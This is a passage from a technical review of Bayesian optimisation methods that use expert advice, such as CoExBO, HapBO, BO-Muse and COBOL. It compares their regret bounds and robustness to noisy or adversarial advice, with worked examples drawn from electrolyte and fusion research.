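The guarantee gives a laboratory little reassurance, because about 84% of the same sum falls in the first 40 trials. If the preference and the surrogate differ by at most 2 mS/cm and the exploration bonus is at most 4 mS/cm, E is 6. The bound then allows an average loss from bad advice of 3.8 mS/cm per trial over those 40 trials. That is almost the whole difference between the baseline electrolyte in Dave and colleagues' experiment and the best mixture they reported. Real losses would normally be much smaller, but the guarantee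 does not rule out large ones.

### Tests with unreliable and flipped answers

Adachi and colleagues also tested CoExBO's robustness on the four-variable Ackley function, which has many minor peaks. They gave the system 10, 100 or 500 initial comparisons, so that its preference model ranged from uncertain to confident. The simulated expert judged settings with a noise variance of 0.1, 1 or 100, and in two further versions they flipped the expert's feedback to imitate an adversary.

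As the answers got worse, CoExBO's performance after 100 trials fell less than that of a version that used πBO's rule. Adachi and colleagues say this is because measurements outweigh CoExBO's preference near past trials, while πBO's multiplier weakens only on a fixed schedule.

With flipped answers, CoExBO appeared to do slightly better than plain UCB, but the difference was within the standard error, and Adachi and colleagues do not count it as an advantage. They suggest that bad advice may act like random variation in κ, which other researchers have found can speed up a search.

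These tests measured regret at trial 100, when the preference's weight is at most 1/101. They are good evidence that CoExBO recovers from bad advice on this function, but they don't show how much the advice raised regret in the first 10 or 20 trials. In the battery study, where each search lasted 40 trials, one participant kept trusting their own preferences even as the surrogate improved. Adachi and colleagues credit the no-harm guarantee with steering such users towards the optimum. But the guarantee applies only in the limit, so any steering within 40 trials must have come from the shrinking weight.

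### The same rule in fusion research

HL-MBO, the system for choosing laser pulses, reuses CoExBO's fading term. It replaces UCB with expected improvement and the Gaussian process with a neural network trained in advance on related tasks. For the fusion problem, those tasks came from a physics simulator, and the researchers altered the simulator's physics to create the test task.

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* cites CoExBO for its no-harm guarantee and adds an argument of its own. The argument shows that the preference's weight tends to zero and the network's weight to one. It contains no bound on regret, and CoExBO's proof does not carry over directly, since Adachi and colleagues describe it as specific to UCB. (They do expect fading to ensure convergence with any acquisition function.)

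The baseline is also different. As the preferences fade, HL-MBO approaches the same pretrained network without preferences, rather than a standard optimiser that learns only from the current experiment. If the network learned something false about real fusion shots from the simulations, removing the physicists' advice would return the search to a misleading model and might discard the best correction available.

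The researchers set γ to 0.1, ten times CoExBO's value, and allowed 10 shots. The preference's weight is therefore at most 91% at the first shot, 38% at the fourth and 9% at the tenth. The other methods needed nine shots to reach the optimum. HL-MBO needed only the first four, which had the least protection against bad advice.

In a robustness test of HL-MBO, the expert compared pairs drawn from the worst part of the search space. HL-MBO did worse than with good pairs, but still beat CoExBO and matched NAP, a pretrained optimiser that uses no expert, on most tasks. The expert's answers were not reversed in this test. In a separate test, the answers were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, so no expert was wrong more often than chance. The comparisons with CoExBO and NAP also don't show how HL-MBO with bad advice performs against its own network without advice, which is the comparison a no-harm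 guarantee would have to cover.

### Influence with a fixed bound

A second way to limit advice is to cap its effect and leave the cap in place for the whole search. HapBO does this with the multiplier

M(x) = (1 − α) + α π(x)

where π is a belief between 0 and 1 and α is the trust level, which HapBO never sets above 0.9. The multiplier therefore always lies between 0.1 and 1. However strongly the advice condemns a setting, the setting keeps at least a tenth of its score, and the optimiser will test it if its raw score is more than ten times that of any rival.

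The multiplier comes from α-πBO, which Guay-Hottin and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *HapBO*, α-πBO first rescales the acquisition scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose three settings have scores of 5, 4 and 3 and multipliers of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. HapBO multiplies the raw scores, which gives 0.5, 1.2 and 3, and picks the third setting. α-πBO rescales the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives products of 0.1, 0.15 and 0, and picks the second. It cannot pick the third setting, even though the belief favours it completely, because that setting's rescaled score is 0.

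For expected improvement with exact measurements and a fixed kernel, *HapBO* proves that the multiplier raises the standard upper bound on simple regret by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − α(1 − π(x*)))

where x* is the true optimum. The worst case is full trust in a belief that gives the optimum zero, which makes the factor 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the belief at the optimum is 0.5, the factor is 1.8. If it is 1, the factor is 1 and the bound does not change, however wrong the belief is elsewhere. The same result holds for α-πBO's rescaled version. Unlike Theorem 2 of CoExBO, the result is explicitly about the upper bound, and the paper states that this is not the loss an ordinary search would actually have.

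If the regret bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), as it can with three variables, offsetting a tenfold increase in the bound takes 1,000 times as many trials. For the XGBoost belief document described earlier, with a trust level of 0.455, the bound increases by a factor of at most 1.8, which would take about six times as many trials to offset. These figures compare bounds, and a real search may recover much sooner.

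A fixed multiplier can preserve the rate because it cannot raise an expected improvement of zero. Once the laboratory has measured a setting exactly, testing it again cannot bring any improvement, so its score is zero. A wrong belief may therefore delay the search by sending it to poor settings, but it cannot keep the search at one of them.

### How a fixed bound can cost something on every trial

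UCB does not have this property, because a setting whose value is well known keeps a score equal to that value. *HapBO* shows the consequence with a two-option problem.

Suppose electrolyte A has a true value of 1 and electrolyte B a true value of 0.8. The surrogate starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both, and treats them as unrelated. The expert is convinced that B is best, so the belief is 0 for A and 1 for B. With a trust level of 0.9, the multipliers are 0.1 for A and 1 for B.

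Once the laboratory knows both values well, A scores about 0.1 and B about 0.8, so the optimiser tests B. A would need a UCB of at least 8 to be chosen. Each trial of B loses 0.2 compared with A, which adds up to about 200 over 1,000 trials. In the proof κ keeps growing, so the optimiser occasionally returns to A, but the number of returns grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. The average shortfall therefore stays close to 0.2, and cumulative regret grows linearly.

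This is consistent with the factor of ten, because that result concerns simple regret, while the linear growth is in cumulative regret. The optimiser must eventually test A, because κ grows without limit and A's uncertainty stays high until it is measured. From then on, the best setting tested has a shortfall of zero, though cumulative regret keeps rising. That rise would matter more to a factory that has to sell the product of every trial than to a chemist looking for one good recipe.

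With the schedule for κ from Srinivas and colleagues' proof and a 10% chance of failure, the optimiser in this example would first test A after more than a million trials. At a lower trust level of 0.455, A's multiplier is 0.545, and with measurement noise of 0.1 the optimiser would normally test A on the second trial. It would still spend most later trials on B, since 0.545 is less than 0.8.

The laboratory may also test A without recognising that it is better. With noisy measurements, one disappointing result could lead the laboratory to recommend B, and the multiplier makes a second test of A less likely. The proof does not cover the final recommendation, and the factor of ten does not apply to UCB or to noisy measurements, which most laboratories have.

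With UCB, the damage also depends on where the objective's zero is set, because a percentage cut takes more from a larger number. At a trust level of 0.455, A needs an exploration bonus of about 0.5 to beat a well-measured B when their values are 1 and 0.8. Adding 10 to both values raises the bonus A needs to 8.8. A laboratory should therefore measure the objective from a known lower limit, such as the worst acceptable conductivity. *HapBO* treats this choice of zero as part of the method.

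If the trust level fades in proportion to 1/t, the extra cumulative regret grows logarithmically with the number of trials instead of linearly, for any belief. HapBO still keeps trust constant by default, on the grounds that real campaigns of 8 to 30 trials are judged by the best setting they find.

Some evidence supports using a bounded multiplier. When both rules were given the same beliefs, the bounded multiplier and πBO's fading one performed equally well by the end if the belief was good, and the bounded one was more robust if the belief was mediocre or misleading. The loss from a misleading belief depended on the trust level, as the theory suggests. Since that level rises with stated confidence, an expert who is confident but wrong gets the least protection.

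### Trials reserved for the algorithm

Another way to limit the expert's influence is to reserve some of the trials for the algorithm. *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023) divides the search into pairs of trials. In each pair, the expert chooses one setting however they like, the algorithm chooses the other by UCB, and the laboratory tests both. The expert and the algorithm then see both results.

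Even if the expert chooses at random or tries to sabotage the search, the algorithm is still running an ordinary UCB search, except that each trial comes with an extra measurement at an arbitrary setting, which doubles the number of measurements. The extra measurement can only make the surrogate more accurate, so the algorithm's own trials keep their usual convergence rate, provided the objective suits the surrogate's kernel.

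Adachi and colleagues object that when one partner is much weaker, that partner's trials are wasted and convergence is worse than with ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Whether they are right depends on which trials are counted. Gupta and colleagues count only the better trial in each pair. If regret shrinks like one over the square root of the number of trials, losing half the trials makes it about 1.4 times as large but doesn't change the rate. If every trial counts, however, a partner who always picks the same terrible setting adds the same loss to every pair, so cumulative regret grows linearly.

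BO-Muse's second purpose is to compensate for experts' tendency to favour options they already know to be good. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which people showed this tendency strongly, and argue that specialists are even more prone to it. They therefore multiply the square of the algorithm's κ by 7, making κ about 2.6 times as large. Assuming that the expert has a useful and improving model of the objective, they prove a regret bound that is a kind of average of the expert's bound and the algorithm's.

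This extra exploration makes sense when the expert is refining good settings. If the expert is useless, nobody refines them, and the algorithm spends its half of the budget mostly on uncertain regions. The rate stays the same, because multiplying κ by a constant does not affect it, but a short search could give worse results. In simulations, pairing the expert with an algorithm that only explored gave poor results.

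The simulated experts in these tests all followed a form of Bayesian optimisation, so only the proof supports the claim of protection against sabotage. Gupta and colleagues also recruited eight postdocs and postgraduates to tune two types of classifier, with 30 trials each after three random ones. The four who worked with BO-Muse found better settings on average than the four who worked alone.

One impact expert used the system to design a spacecraft shield. For the first eight pairs, the expert refined familiar designs and seemed to ignore the algorithm's suggestions. The expert then began borrowing from them and arrived at an unusual shield with a polymer outer layer against a metal backing, which was the best of the experiment. This shows how reserved trials can give an expert new options they would not have asked for, but a single run without a comparison cannot show that the expert would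 have missed this design working alone.

*Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024) divides control differently, with the user setting one of two variables in every trial and the algorithm setting the other. The algorithm plans several steps ahead, using a model of a user who explores and changes their mind more slowly than the evidence warrants. This planning helped find the best setting as long as the user did not explore too much.

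Reserving a variable protects the search less than reserving whole trials. If there are two variables with ten levels each and the user never changes the salt concentration, the algorithm can try only 10 of the 100 settings, however many trials it gets. In BO-Muse, it could try all 100.

### Searches of 12 to 40 trials

The rat-muscle experiment that tested HapBO allowed 12 trials and the battery study allowed 40, so how each rule behaves over 12 to 40 trials matters more than how it behaves in the limit. The table assumes that the advice assigns the true optimum a belief of 0.01, and uses the constants from the examples above.

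| Trials so far | πBO: share of its score the optimum keeps | HapBO: share of its score the optimum keeps | CoExBO: greatest weight of the preference | BO-Muse: trials chosen by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 11% | 41% | 6 |
| 20 | 10% | 11% | 20% | 10 |
| 40 | 32% | 11% | 6% | 20 |
| 100 | 63% | 11% | 1% | 50 |

With these constants, HapBO's bound protects the optimum better than πBO's fading for the first 20 trials and less well after that. A laboratory can change this by choosing a different c. Hvarfner and colleagues' rule sets c to a tenth of the budget, so c would be 1.2 for a 12-trial search, and the optimum would already have 16% of its score by the third trial. CoExBO's column is not directly comparable, because a weight of 41% does little harm if the preference and the surrogate roughly agree.

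All four rules also restrict good advice, because none of them distinguishes it from bad advice. CoExBO reduces any preference, correct or false, to 1/17 of the combined prediction by trial 40, and BO-Muse gives an expert only half the trials, even one who is nearly always right. Fading restricts good advice the least, because an expert's early successes stay in the data after the expert's influence has gone. It works less well for a laboratory that expects to run only 12 trials, because a rule that fades fast enough to protect against a wrong expert also removes most of the help from a good one.

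## Testing advice against measured results

A laboratory cannot tell good advice from bad until it has measurements to compare with the advice. COBOL, the accept-or-reject system of Xu and colleagues, makes this comparison before every trial. It has a no-harm guarantee and a handover guarantee, a proof that it queries the expert less and less often as it learns.

### How COBOL models the expert

COBOL assumes that the expert's answers follow a rejection score g:

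P(expert rejects x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of rejection, a score of 2 means 88% and a score of −2 means 12%.

COBOL's confidence set, described earlier, contains every sufficiently smooth g whose log-likelihood is within a margin of the best-fitting one's. At a given setting, g_low and g_high are the lowest and highest scores given by any g in the set. COBOL guesses the smoothness limit, starting at 1 and doubling it whenever the doubled limit would allow a much better fit to the answers.

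The labels affect only this model. COBOL fits the objective's surrogate to measurements alone, so wrong answers cannot distort the predictions it uses to check the advice, though they can still waste trials. In EA-BO, a wrong answer directly changes the surrogate's predictions.

### Two candidates and two tests

Each step of COBOL runs as follows, restated here for maximisation. The lower confidence bound (LCB) is the surrogate's mean minus κ standard deviations.

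1. COBOL finds the unadvised candidate, which is the setting with the highest UCB.
2. It finds the advised candidate, which is the setting with the highest UCB(x) − λ g_low(x), where λ is a weight.
3. It checks whether the advised candidate's UCB is at least as high as the highest LCB anywhere in the space.
4. It checks whether the surrogate's standard deviation at the unadvised candidate is at most η times that at the advised one. The trust parameter η is 3 by default.
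5. If either check fails, the laboratory tests the unadvised candidate, and COBOL does not consult the expert.
6. If both checks pass, COBOL looks at the gap between g_high and g_low at the advised candidate. If the gap is above a threshold, it asks the expert. Otherwise the laboratory tests the candidate straight away.
7. If the expert accepts, the laboratory tests the candidate. If the expert rejects, COBOL updates the confidence set and returns to the first step without a trial.

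The weight λ rises when even the most favourable function in the confidence set predicts that the expert will probably reject the advised candidate, and falls otherwise. This update does not use measurements directly, so a high λ means the expert is hard to satisfy, whether or not they are right. The two checks protect against bad advice.

Suppose κ is 2 and the best-known electrolyte has a predicted conductivity of 12.0 mS/cm with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its LCB is 11.6, the highest of any electrolyte. The unadvised candidate has a mean of 11.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so its UCB is 14.0. The table shows three separate cases, each with a different advised candidate.

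| Advised candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | UCB (must be at least 11.6) | Ratio of standard deviations (must be at most 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11.5 | 0.8 | 13.1 | 1.9 | Passes |
| Q | 9.5 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 1.7 | Refused |
| R | 12.0 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 3.8 | Refused |

Suppose the plausible rejection scores at P run from −1.2 to 0.4, which correspond to a 23% to 60% chance of rejection. The gap of 1.6 is above a threshold of 0.1, so COBOL queries the chemist. The chemist accepts P, and the laboratory tests it.

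COBOL rejects Q because even an optimistic estimate of its conductivity is below a pessimistic estimate for the best electrolyte known so far. R may be good, but COBOL rejects it because the laboratory already knows its conductivity fairly well, while that of the unadvised candidate is far more uncertain. Without this second check, a chemist could keep the laboratory retesting a favourite recipe, since the best recipe known so far always passes the first check.

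### The no-harm bound and the price of trust

The first of the two guarantees in Theorem 4.1 is that, with high probability, the cumulative regret after n trials is at most of the order of γ√n, where γ is the maximum information gain for the objective. With a squared-exponential kernel and d variables, this bound grows like √n (log n)^(d+1), so the average regret per trial tends to zero.

The proof is short enough to follow here. As long as the objective stays inside the surrogate's confidence band, the advised candidate's shortfall is at most

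[UCB(unadvised) − UCB(advised)] + 2κσ(advised)

The first check limits the bracket to 2κσ(unadvised), which the second limits to 2κησ(advised). The total is therefore at most 2(1 + η)κσ(advised), and summing this over all trials gives the bound. For an ordinary UCB search, the corresponding limit is 2κσ at the tested setting.

Trusting the expert therefore multiplies the bound by a constant factor. The steps above give this factor as 1 + η, which is 4 at the default η. Xu and colleagues give it as (2 + η)/4, or 1.25, in their main text, but the final line of their proof implies 2 + η, or 5. The proof's figure is higher than ours because it adds the limits for advised and unadvised trials as if each trial were both. If the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, offsetting a factor of 4 takes 16 times as many trials.

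The theorem assumes that the search space is bounded, that measurement noise rarely takes extreme values, and that the objective and the rejection score are both smooth in the sense their kernels define, with known limits. It also assumes that each label is a random draw from one fixed g. The first bound does not need the assumptions about g, because its proof uses only the two checks and the surrogate. It therefore holds even if the expert lies, changes their mind or answers at random. But it relies on the surrogate's confidence band, so a badly chosen kernel could cause the method to accept poor advice or reject good advice.

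The theorem does not guarantee that good advice speeds up the search, and Xu and colleagues argue that such a guarantee may be incompatible with robustness. They also describe a variant that drops both checks and searches only the settings the expert might accept. Its regret bound is tighter if those settings include the best one, but a wrong expert could permanently exclude it.

### When COBOL stops asking

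The second part of the theorem limits the number of questions in T steps to the order of

γ_g² log(T N / δ)

where γ_g is the maximum information gain for the rejection score and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. N is the number of functions needed to approximate every allowed rejection score to within 1/T. This bound also stops an adversary from blocking the search by rejecting everything. Each rejection uses up a step without a trial, but COBOL can only ask while its uncertainty about the answer is above the threshold.

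Whether the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps depends on the kernel for the expert's belief.

| Kernel | Growth in questions over T steps | Slower than T? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | (log T)³ | Yes |
| Squared exponential, d variables | (log T)^(3(d+1)) | Yes |
| Matérn with smoothness ν, d variables | T^(2d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1)) + d/ν) (log T)³ | Only if ν is above about 2.4 for one variable, 6 for two or 10.7 for three |

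The Matérn condition is strict. Practitioners often set ν to 3/2 or 5/2, and the only case that meets the condition is 5/2 with a single variable. With a squared-exponential kernel and three variables, the bound grows like (log T)^12. Ignoring constants, this stays above T until about 10^20 steps, so the bound allows a question at every step of any real campaign.

The theory's margin for the confidence set is also much wider than the one used in practice. With δ at 1%, the set could not exclude any allowed function until the expert had given at least 570 answers. COBOL's default settings start with a margin of 0.01 and adjust it from the data. A laboratory therefore has to judge the handover from experiments, where the results are encouraging. The number of questions levelled off within 200 steps on four of five test functions, but was still rising on the fifth, which had five variables.

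The bound also assumes that the expert doesn't learn during the search. Xu and colleagues simulated an expert whose accuracy improved and had COBOL discard all but the last five labels. This helped slightly at first, but COBOL then queried the expert much more often, because discarding labels increased its uncertainty again.

### COBOL's experiments

In the simulations on the four-variable Ackley function, Xu and colleagues varied how closely the expert's labels followed the true objective. They repeated each search ten times, starting with three random trials and ten labels. The most accurate expert accepted the best setting 99.8% of the time, and the next most accurate accepted it 95% of the time. A third answered at random. Two adversaries accepted the best setting only 5% and 0.2% of the time, while readily accepting bad ones.

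Accurate labels sped up the search, and the more accurate expert helped more. With random or adversarial labels, COBOL converged at about the same rate as the plain optimiser. In a longer test with the worst adversary, it reached the same regret as the plain optimiser within 200 trials, even with η at 100. The curves for η at 10 and 100 were almost identical, although the factor in the bound rises from 11 to 101. The first check probably explains this, because it rejects settings that the measurements have ruled out, whatever η is.

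In tests on five standard functions with two to five variables, with an expert who accepted the best setting 95% of the time, COBOL beat the plain optimiser, random trials and a method that simply tested settings the expert would accept. COBOL took about ten seconds on average to choose each setting.

The battery experiments involved four people with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. They worked on four kinds of electrolyte, each with three variables, and the goal was to find the highest conductivity in 40 trials. Two electrolytes were familiar or nearly so: a standard mixture of carbonate solvents, and the same mixture with methyl acetate replacing one solvent. The other two were an ionic liquid, which is a salt that is liquid without a solvent, and a polymer containing ceramic nanoparticles.

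On the standard mixture, the experts agreed on roughly the right amount of salt and of one solvent, but not on the ratio of the other two. None of them knew methyl acetate, but they reasoned from its molecular structure that conductivity would peak at about 1.5 mol of salt per litre, close to the true 1.35. COBOL beat every other method on both of these electrolytes.

On the polymer, the experts made a systematic error. They correctly predicted that the particles would clump, but expected this to produce a peak at an intermediate particle size. In the data, the peak was at an intermediate amount of ceramic, and smaller particles were always better. On both new materials, the settings experts chose by hand did worse than random ones. A V and colleagues' correction method and CoExBO, which both rely heavily on the expert, had difficulty converging. COBOL matched the plain optimiser, as did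 Khoshvishkaie and colleagues' method, which relies on the expert less.

In these tests, a single rule worked with both good and bad advice, which no fixed level of trust did. However, each expert labelled 50 random settings per electrolyte in advance, and a model fitted to those labels generated the answers to COBOL's questions in place of live responses. COBOL represents experts with the same kind of model, so its assumptions about the labels held exactly. The trials were also simulated, using functions fitted to published measurements. Because the rival methods used other forms of advice, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the two checks from that of accept-or-reject labels.

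Xu and colleagues estimate that making and testing a real prototype cell takes at least a week, while a label takes from a few seconds to several minutes. For a laboratory making such cells, COBOL helps mainly by protecting against bad trials, and asking fewer questions matters much less.

### Testing a whole belief

COBOL assesses one setting at a time, but an expert may give a belief function for the whole space. According to *HapBO*, BOPrO (described earlier) combines such a belief with a model learned from the data into a "pseudo-posterior", in which the belief loses influence as measurements contradict it.

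The more strongly an expert holds a mistaken belief, the more trials it takes to overturn it. As a simplified example, suppose the expert considers mixture A ten times as likely as B to be best, and each trial multiplies those odds by 0.8. After 11 trials, B is considered more likely to be best. If the expert had started at 1,000 to 1, this would take 31 trials. Weighing evidence this way does not require a separate decision about whether the expert is wrong, but a confident mistake could last for most of a 40-trial search.

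DynaBO, from *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), lets users add new beliefs during the search. It checks each belief against its surrogate model and rejects those that look misleading. The influence of accepted beliefs fades over time. A threshold sets how strict the check is, and −0.15 gave a good balance between accepting useful beliefs and rejecting misleading ones. Even when users repeatedly supplied deceptive beliefs, DynaBO performed as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

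Rejecting a whole belief penalises a chemist who is only partly wrong, as EA-BO's single noise level does, although DynaBO lets the chemist submit a corrected belief. Any check against a surrogate is also weak at the start of a search, when the surrogate has little data and advice is most useful.

### Using a belief to decide when to stop

Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, use advice to end a search early. They start from successive halving, a method for tuning machine-learning models. It trains many configurations briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats until one is left. Their version, PSH, also takes the user's prediction of how well each configuration will eventually perform. It stops once the budget used exceeds the largest value, over all rivals j, of

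(4RΣ / Δ²) × [ ln(2R(K/2 − 1)/δ) − (m_best − m_j) Δ / (2s²) ]

Here K is the number of configurations, R is the number of rounds, Σ is the remaining variance in the predictions of final performance, and δ is the allowed chance of error. Δ is the estimated gap between the best configuration and rival j, or the smallest difference that matters to the user, if that is larger. The user's predictions for these two configurations are m_best and m_j, with standard deviation s.

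With 256 configurations, eight rounds and a δ of 5%, the logarithm is 10.6. The second term is 6 when the actual gap is 0.1, the user predicts a gap of 0.3 and s is 0.05, which reduces the required budget by 57%. If the user predicts the same gap in the wrong direction, the required budget rises by 57%. However, PSH never exceeds the budget set in advance, so it runs for at most as long as ordinary successive halving.

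On a synthetic problem, a belief based on the configurations' ranking reduced the number of evaluations from 1,150 to 256. On LCBench, a set of neural-network tuning problems, it reduced the budget by about 35% with almost no loss of quality. A reversed ranking had no significant effect on either the budget or the result.

The proof is less reassuring about misleading beliefs than these results suggest. It assumes that predictions from partial training become accurate enough, and Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail. The formula also refers to the truly best configuration, which the running algorithm doesn't know, so it has to use the current leader. If the user wrongly puts that leader 0.6 ahead of every rival in the example above, the second term becomes 12 and the required budget is negative, so the belief alone would satisfy this stopping rule. The budget cap prevents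 a mistaken user from prolonging the search, but PSH can still stop too soon with the wrong answer. A reversed ranking is a mild test of this danger because it favours the worst configurations, which are the easiest to detect by measurement.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

An expert can also serve as another source of data. Multi-fidelity optimisation combines resource-intensive measurements with approximations that take fewer resources, such as simulations. Blumer and colleagues cite *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, by Mikkola and colleagues (2023), for showing that a human expert can provide these imperfect approximations, and for the risk that relying too much on such a source makes the search worse.

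In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) analyse how this can happen. Their learner chooses repeatedly among a few options and sees the outcomes of an expert's choices, but not the choices themselves. A naive learner assumes the expert always picks the best option. If the expert makes occasional mistakes, this learner still finds the truth, but more slowly. If an adversary corrupts enough of the outcomes, it becomes "confidently wrong" and its regret grows linearly.

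Suppose a laboratory has two theories about two electrolytes and considers them equally likely. The table gives the chance that each electrolyte passes a test.

| | Electrolyte A | Electrolyte B |
|---|---|---|
| First theory (true) | 90% | 60% |
| Second theory | 40% | 60% |

A hostile expert tests only B and truthfully reports six passes in ten tests. The naive learner assumes that these results came from the best electrolyte. On that assumption, the first theory predicts a 90% pass rate and the second predicts 60%, so the learner now favours the second by 22 to 1. After 100 results with the same pass rate, the odds are more than 10 trillion to 1.

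The learner then chooses B, which passes 60% of the time under both theories, so only a test of A could reveal the mistake. A learner without expert data would have had an even chance of trying A first and would soon have discovered that it was better. With enough misleading data, the naive learner does worse than it would with none, even though every result the expert reported was genuine.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose estimating the expert's habits and the state of the world together. In the example, a learner that starts by considering every mixture of A and B equally likely for the expert would favour the second theory by only 1.4 to 1 after ten results. At each step, the learner then chooses between the expert's outcome and its own, taking whichever it expects to reveal more about the best option. This remedy still assumes that the expert's habits are fixed and that the expert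 cannot invent results.

### Training an optimiser on unreliable advisers

FICBO, a system by Blumer and colleagues, learns from many simulated advisers how advice can go wrong. Its transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trains on artificial search problems before it is applied to a real one. In one set of problems, the adviser uses different variables from the optimiser. In the other, the adviser gives the real factors the wrong weights and may also consider irrelevant ones. The simulations also distort the advice with noise, constant shifts, smooth biases or regions where it is unreliable.

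During a real search, the network takes the results so far and the adviser's score for every candidate as input, then chooses the next trial. It has no explicit parameter for how much to trust the adviser. Training rewards choices that improve on the best result so far, so the network has to learn to adjust how closely it follows the adviser based on the early trials.

The table shows results for the aerofoil problem described earlier, in which the adviser judges by lift alone, and for a version in which the adviser is a less accurate simulator of the true objective. The score is the sum, over 30 trials, of the gap between the best setting found so far and the best available, with the initial gap scaled to 1. Lower scores are better.

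| Method | Less accurate simulator | Lift alone |
|---|---|---|
| FICBO, trained on advisers with different variables | 0.014 | 4.3 |
| FICBO, trained on advisers with wrong weights | 0.020 | 3.6 |
| πBO-style rule with expected improvement | 0.097 | 7.8 |
| Following the adviser alone | 0.020 | 24.2 |
| Random trials | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| FICBO, trained on advisers who saw the whole objective | 0.021 | 24.6 |

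FICBO followed the good adviser throughout and largely abandoned the misleading one within a few trials. The last row shows how much this depends on its training. When the simulated advisers could see the whole objective, FICBO learned to trust advice too much and did no better on the lift problem than blindly following the adviser. Removing the added distortions from training also worsened its results. The version trained on wrong weights went from 3.6 to 10.4.

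FICBO has no special procedure for errors unlike those in its training, so it interprets them using the patterns it has learned, and no theorem limits how much they can harm its performance. Blumer and colleagues tested it on the two-variable Branin function with advice that varied smoothly but ranked settings wrongly across the whole space. Methods that relied heavily on this advice searched misleading regions, and the researchers suggest that the case fell outside the training distribution. On the chemical reactor problem, the version trained on different variables was more robust than the one trained on wrong weights, so the choice of simulated mistakes matters even between two broad sets. The tests covered only problems with two or three variables and advisers who never change their minds, whereas a chemist could revise their advice after seeing results.

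Blumer and colleagues offer a way to check whether an adviser resembles those in training, by comparing the pattern of the adviser's errors with the simulated errors. But this requires measured values to compare with the advice, and a laboratory has few at the start. COBOL's two checks do not assume a particular kind of mistake, and its no-harm bound does not depend on how the advised candidate was chosen. In principle, a laboratory could therefore use FICBO to propose a setting and apply COBOL's checks before testing it.

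## Guarantees when the expert's answers are the only evidence

COBOL's checks need measurements. Every no-harm guarantee needs them too, because it compares a search that uses advice with the same optimiser working without it. When the objective is itself a preference, as when someone is choosing the settings of a wearable device, the person's answers are the only data, so no optimiser can work without them and there is nothing to compare the search with.

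When the expert's answers are the only evidence, a guarantee can only bound how many answers it takes to find what the expert prefers, under some assumption about how the answers go wrong. It cannot protect against systematic error, because collecting more answers does not remove that error.

### Honest but noisy answers

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm called MR-LPF, which works in rounds. Each question in a round asks the expert to compare the two settings whose difference in utility is most uncertain. At the end of the round, the algorithm discards any setting that, even on an optimistic estimate, would lose to another remaining setting more often than not, so later questions compare better settings. A budget of 1,000 questions splits into rounds of 32, 179, 424 and 365.

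The regret for a question here is the average amount by which the best setting's chance of beating each of the two settings exceeds 50%. If those chances are 60% and 70%, the regret is 0.15. With high probability, the cumulative regret after T questions is at most of the order of √(γT), ignoring logarithms, where γ is the maximum information gain. Halving the final shortfall takes about four times as many questions with a squared-exponential kernel, and about nine times as many with three variables and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2.

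The proof assumes that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with one fixed utility function, and that this function's roughness, as measured by a known kernel, is within a known limit. The proof also applies only to searches longer than a certain threshold.

Earlier bounds were weaker when some questions had obvious answers, because those answers reveal little about how much the two settings differ in utility. Let h be the smallest value of p(1 − p) over all pairs, where p is the probability that the expert prefers one setting to the other. It is 0.25 if every pair is a tie and about 0.01 if the expert prefers one setting 99% of the time in the most one-sided pair. A 2024 bound by Pásztor and colleagues contained a factor of 1/h², which is about 10,000 when h is 0.01. MR-LPF removes this factor from the long-run bound because its later rounds compare only settings with similar utility,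 though a small h still widens the margin of error in the first round.

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of preference answers a search needs grows at the same rate as the number of direct measurements. Their argument treats a comparison as two noisy measurements of which the learner sees only the order. When the two options are nearly tied, the order keeps three quarters of the information in the numerical difference. But this assumes that the instrument is as noisy as the expert. If the instrument's noise is a tenth of the expert's, the search needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons as measurements, even though both numbers grow at the same rate. Kayal and colleagues also call the match an informal justification, because the known lower bound for measurements assumes normal noise and the Bradley-Terry model does not.

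In tests, including one that used reviews of 275 restaurants, MR-LPF had lower average regret than Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm. MR-LPF did poorly at first because its early rounds only explore.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, extend the result to utility functions that no kernel describes. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair with the highest total estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two. When utility is a weighted sum of d features, the regret is of the order of

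2d√T + d³/h

The first term matches a known lower bound up to constants and logarithms, which is why Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe preferences as no less efficient than direct rewards. But with three features and an h of 0.01, the second term stays larger until about 200,000 comparisons (ignoring constants and logarithms), which is more than any one person will answer.

### Random flips

Now suppose that each answer has a fixed chance ε of being the opposite of what the expert meant, for instance because they misread which recipe was on the left. If A would win with probability p, the learner sees A win with probability

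(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Flips therefore pull every preference towards 50%, multiplying its distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. *ROPO* (2024) derives an equivalent formula for language models and shows that a standard training method learns the shrunken probability instead of the true one.

The number of answers needed to tell a preference from a tie grows with the inverse square of the preference's distance from 50%. Flipping each answer with probability ε multiplies that distance by 1 − 2ε, so the number of answers needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table applies this to a chemist who picks the better mixture 65% of the time before any flips.

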